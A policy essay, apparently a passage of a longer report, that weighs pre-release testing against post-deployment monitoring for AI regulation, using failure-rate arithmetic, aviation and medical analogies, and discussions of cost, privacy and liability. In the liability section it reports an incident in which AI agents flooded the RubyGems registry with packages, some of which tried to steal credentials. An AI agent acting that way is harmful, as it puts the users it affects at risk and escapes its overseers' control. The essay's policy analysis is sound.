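Coleman and Michael Pencina, the chief data scientist at Duke Health, consider the FDA's review of medical devices before sale necessary but insufficient, because some faults take time to appear. If a device might change its outputs as it takes in new data, they would also have the maker's original test repeated, often at first and then less often if the results stayed stable. If a device's outputs vary because of how its software works, they would have hospitals collect data on errors and safety events. They would exempt devices that could do little harm from both checks.

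Coleman and Pencina want companies to join voluntarily, and expect fear of lawsuits and bad publicity to persuade them. This seems optimistic, since a company with a poor product has the most to lose from being monitored. But the proposal shows what "scaled to risk" could mean in practice, which many other calls for proportionate rules leave vague.

Few of these writers would rely on only one kind of evidence. Stoica would still use tests, and Frazier and Reddie expect any effective regime to combine several approaches, in which large amounts of computing power might trigger closer scrutiny. The writers disagree mainly about how much evidence regulators should demand before release. One way to decide is to estimate how much harm a system could do before evidence from use revealed a fault.

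### How long a warning takes

Suppose that people use a system 10,000 times a day and that it fails seriously once in every 100,000 uses, or once every ten days. If people report one failure in ten, the number of reports per day is

10,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 = 0.01.

On average, the first report therefore arrives after 100 days and about ten failures. The chance that no report has arrived after t days is e^(−0.01t), which is 37% after 100 days and 5% after 300.

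If a system fails once every ten days on average and people report every failure, a regulator receives the first report after about ten days. One report may be enough to start an investigation, but the regulator can learn little from it about how often the system fails. Estimating the rate of reports to within about 60% either way would require ten reports. If people reported only one failure in ten, collecting ten reports would take 1,000 days and 100 failures on average.

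The average number of failures up to the first report is 1/q, where q is the share that people report. It does not depend on how many people use the system or how often it fails. But more failures occur while the company investigates and fixes the fault. If this takes D days, with N uses a day and a failure rate of f, the total is

1/q + N × f × D.

The table assumes that the fix takes 30 days.

| Failure rate | Share reported | Average wait for first report | Failures before the fix |
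|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One in ten | 100 days | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | All | 10 days | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in ten | 1 day | 10 + 300 = 310 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 2.4 hours | 1 + 300 = 301 |

Better reporting makes a big difference if failures are rare, but hardly any if they are common and the fix is slow. Common failures, however, are easy to find before release. In a test on 3,000 realistic cases, a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 95% chance of failing at least once, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 3% chance. The test would probably keep the first system off the market but miss the fault in the second, which monitoring could find after about ten failures. This is a good argument for requiring both, and the test need not be enormous. Starting with a small release would also help by reducing the number of failures during the 30 days.

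Waiting for more tests can also do harm. If the system prevents one serious mistake a day that staff would otherwise make, an extra year of testing allows 365 such mistakes, far more than the 13 failures in the first row. The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring is therefore not reckless in itself. But somebody has to show that the system prevents mistakes, and before release the evidence can only come from tests and trials.

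The answer changes if a single failure could be catastrophic, for example by helping someone release a dangerous pathogen. Even complete reporting would then provide a warning only after the catastrophe. To keep the risk of such a failure below 1% a year at 10,000 uses a day, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 365 million. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing this through testing alone would take more than a billion trials without a failure.

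Evaluators therefore cannot assess the risk of such harms by counting failures, whether in tests or in use. They have to rely instead on dangerous-capability tests and on attempts to get past the safeguards. Monitoring still matters as a way to spot attempts at misuse before they succeed.

Near misses can also give an earlier warning of less extreme failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate from health care that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the same were true of the system in the example, and people reported only one near miss in 100, the first report would arrive after about three days instead of 100 days. Someone would still have to recognise the near miss, which is easier when a nurse catches a wrong dose than when a user ignores a chatbot's bad advice.

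Monitoring can replace some early evidence when each failure does limited harm, people notice and report failures, and the provider can quickly correct or withdraw the system. A shop's refund chatbot probably meets these conditions, but a tool that decides who goes to the emergency department probably doesn't, because one failure can kill someone and the provider may never hear about a missed heart attack. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, however good the reports are.

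### Whether aviation and medicine are good models

People who want both kinds of evidence often point to aircraft and drugs. These have stable designs, narrow purposes, operators the regulator can identify, and outcomes that nearly everyone agrees on. AI products vary widely in how far they share these features.

Software that reads mammograms is quite a good match for methods from aviation, such as the ETOPS practice of widening the permitted use as the service record improves. It has one purpose, hospitals know they are using it, and doctors eventually find out which women had cancer. Its maker can keep the design fixed between updates, even if scanners and patients change. The aviation methods could work for such a product if someone counted its failures and its uses.

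A general-purpose model is a much worse match. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every 73 days. If a provider updated the system in the example as often, the chance of receiving at least one report about a version before the next one replaced it would be

1 − e^(−0.01 × 73) ≈ 0.52.

Nearly half the versions would disappear before anyone filed a report on them. ChatGPT has far more users, so reports about it would come sooner, but someone would still have to work out whether a report about last month's model applied to this month's. Repeating the same tests after each update is more useful for AI systems than for an aircraft that stays the same for years.

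Regulators also have no single outcome to count. A plane either lands safely or it doesn't, but the same AI model might write a poem, reject a job applicant and advise on chest pain within a minute. Regulators could count failures separately for each important use, but they would need to know how often people used the model for each. If the model's weights were published, regulators might not know who was running it.

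Aviation's reporting culture may be hard to copy as well. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, this system has received more than two million reports. American railway regulators set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part.

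Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing than the railways, because AI companies compete fiercely and are already reluctant to share information about their models. They also have almost no trade unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. A close relationship between regulator and industry has helped aviation, but in AI it could make the regulator too dependent on the companies.

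The analogy therefore supports separate checks on designs, operators and performance in service, as in aviation, more than it supports aviation's specific methods. For a general-purpose model, regulators would have to apply these checks to each high-risk product built on it and also test the model itself for the dangers that all those products share.

### The costs of requiring both

**Cost to small firms.** Perault points out that large companies can hire dozens of lawyers and engineers to deal with complicated rules, while start-ups can't. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how broad rules on use can also burden ordinary businesses. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that influenced important decisions. It defined "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to write both,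 because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, since a small company can make a dangerous sepsis model. But such a company may not learn much from monitoring. With 100 uses a day instead of 10,000, the first report in the example would arrive after 27 years on average. Small providers should therefore pool their data or rely more on tests. Coleman and Pencina would keep testing cheap by reusing the data from the maker's original submission, so hospitals wouldn't have to hire experts to assemble new test sets. They worry that expensive monitoring would give rich hospitals an even bigger advantage over poor ones.

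**Privacy.** A regulator can't learn much from how a system is used unless someone looks at what happened to people. Coleman and Pencina propose a registry shared by hospitals that use the same device. Software inside each hospital would read the patient records and send out only anonymised summaries, without showing the records to the device's maker or the maker's code to the hospital.

This should be enough to show that one hospital's results are worse than the others', but not why a particular patient received the wrong advice. The original records would have to stay at the hospital, where investigators could consult them if necessary. LawAI suggests that developers keep the evidence of an incident for five years, which is much less intrusive than keeping every conversation for that long.

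Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) criticises a plan for independent bodies to evaluate whole systems, monitor them in use and recertify them after changes. It argues that if the real concern is the misuse of specific capabilities, the plan is an indirect and often inefficient remedy, and could affect which companies succeed for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of their technology. This criticism is fair when the concern is weapons, but less persuasive for a triage tool, which can fail because of its interface or its users even if the underlying model is excellent.

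Companies could avoid some duplication by giving several regulators the same file of test results. Reports could also go to one office that forwards them, as the US Coast Guard's centre for reporting pollution and other incidents already does. Some overlap is useful, though. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the FAA's database, partly because several groups report them. Wei and Heim note that air traffic control staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also submitted.

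**Liability.** If a company documents its system's weaknesses, regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it can use that record against it. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that a documented risk the company has not fixed can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged, while a rival that says little avoids this harm. They propose that independent certifiers verify how systems perform in practice, so that buyers can recognise and reward the better ones. Certification would give companies a reason to collect good evidence, but it might not stop a court from ordering them to hand that evidence over.

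The usual remedy is to protect companies that report. The EU's code of practice already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the European Commission's AI Office could go further and treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face breach, but not about an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, so clearer definitions might help as much as protection.

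Protection should cover a company's reporting but not the harm itself, because otherwise the injured would bear the losses from the company's mistakes. Ball has separately proposed shielding developers from some liability when people misuse their models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, Ball regards this shield as temporary and would not extend it to cases where a developer loses control of a model.

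Punishment and learning are hard to combine in one reporting system, because people who fear fines keep quiet. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both. But mandatory reports can work for serious harms. When American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. Some state laws exempted encrypted data, and companies in those states did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key. A sensible arrangement would make companies report serious harm to a regulator and let their employees report near misses, with protection, to a body that can't punish anyone.

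### Who could supply the evidence

| Evidence | Best placed to supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the system alone | The provider, with outside evaluators repeating the most important ones | The provider may choose flattering tests |
| User studies | The provider and a few deployers, with outside researchers | Cost, and results that may not apply elsewhere |
| Amount of use | The provider if it runs the system, otherwise the deployer | Companies treat the figures as secret |
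| What happened to people | The deployer | It may not find out, or may not look |
| Causes of serious failures | An outside investigator | It needs legal access to records and the system |

Although the provider knows the system best, it often has the least information about the system's consequences. A maker of triage software can count how many patients its product assessed, but only the hospital can find out which of them came back with a heart attack. The deployer therefore has to look for bad outcomes and report them to the provider, which has to combine the results from all its customers. Coleman and Pencina suggest that companies that supply patient-record software could do much of this work, because they already have connections to many hospitals. The FDA would set the goals and leave the daily operation to others.

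People also tend to complain to the company they deal with directly. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of people who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. A regulator that waits for people to write in will miss most of these complaints unless companies have to pass on the serious ones. For a chatbot built on another firm's model, this means the company running the chatbot also has to inform the model's developer.

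Outside evaluators can check what providers say about their own systems. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators can have conflicts of interest when the companies they assess pay them or buy services from them. Evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own independence, including rules on access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when to withdraw from an assessment. A regulator could also choose the evaluator and bill the company.

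Governments are better placed to test for weapons-related capabilities because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. CAISI has voluntary agreements with most of the leading American developers to test their models before launch, according to the Washington Examiner. But these tests won't show whether a bank's chatbot gives customers bad advice. The bank has to provide that evidence and may find it embarrassing, so an outside auditor should be able to check a sample of the conversations.
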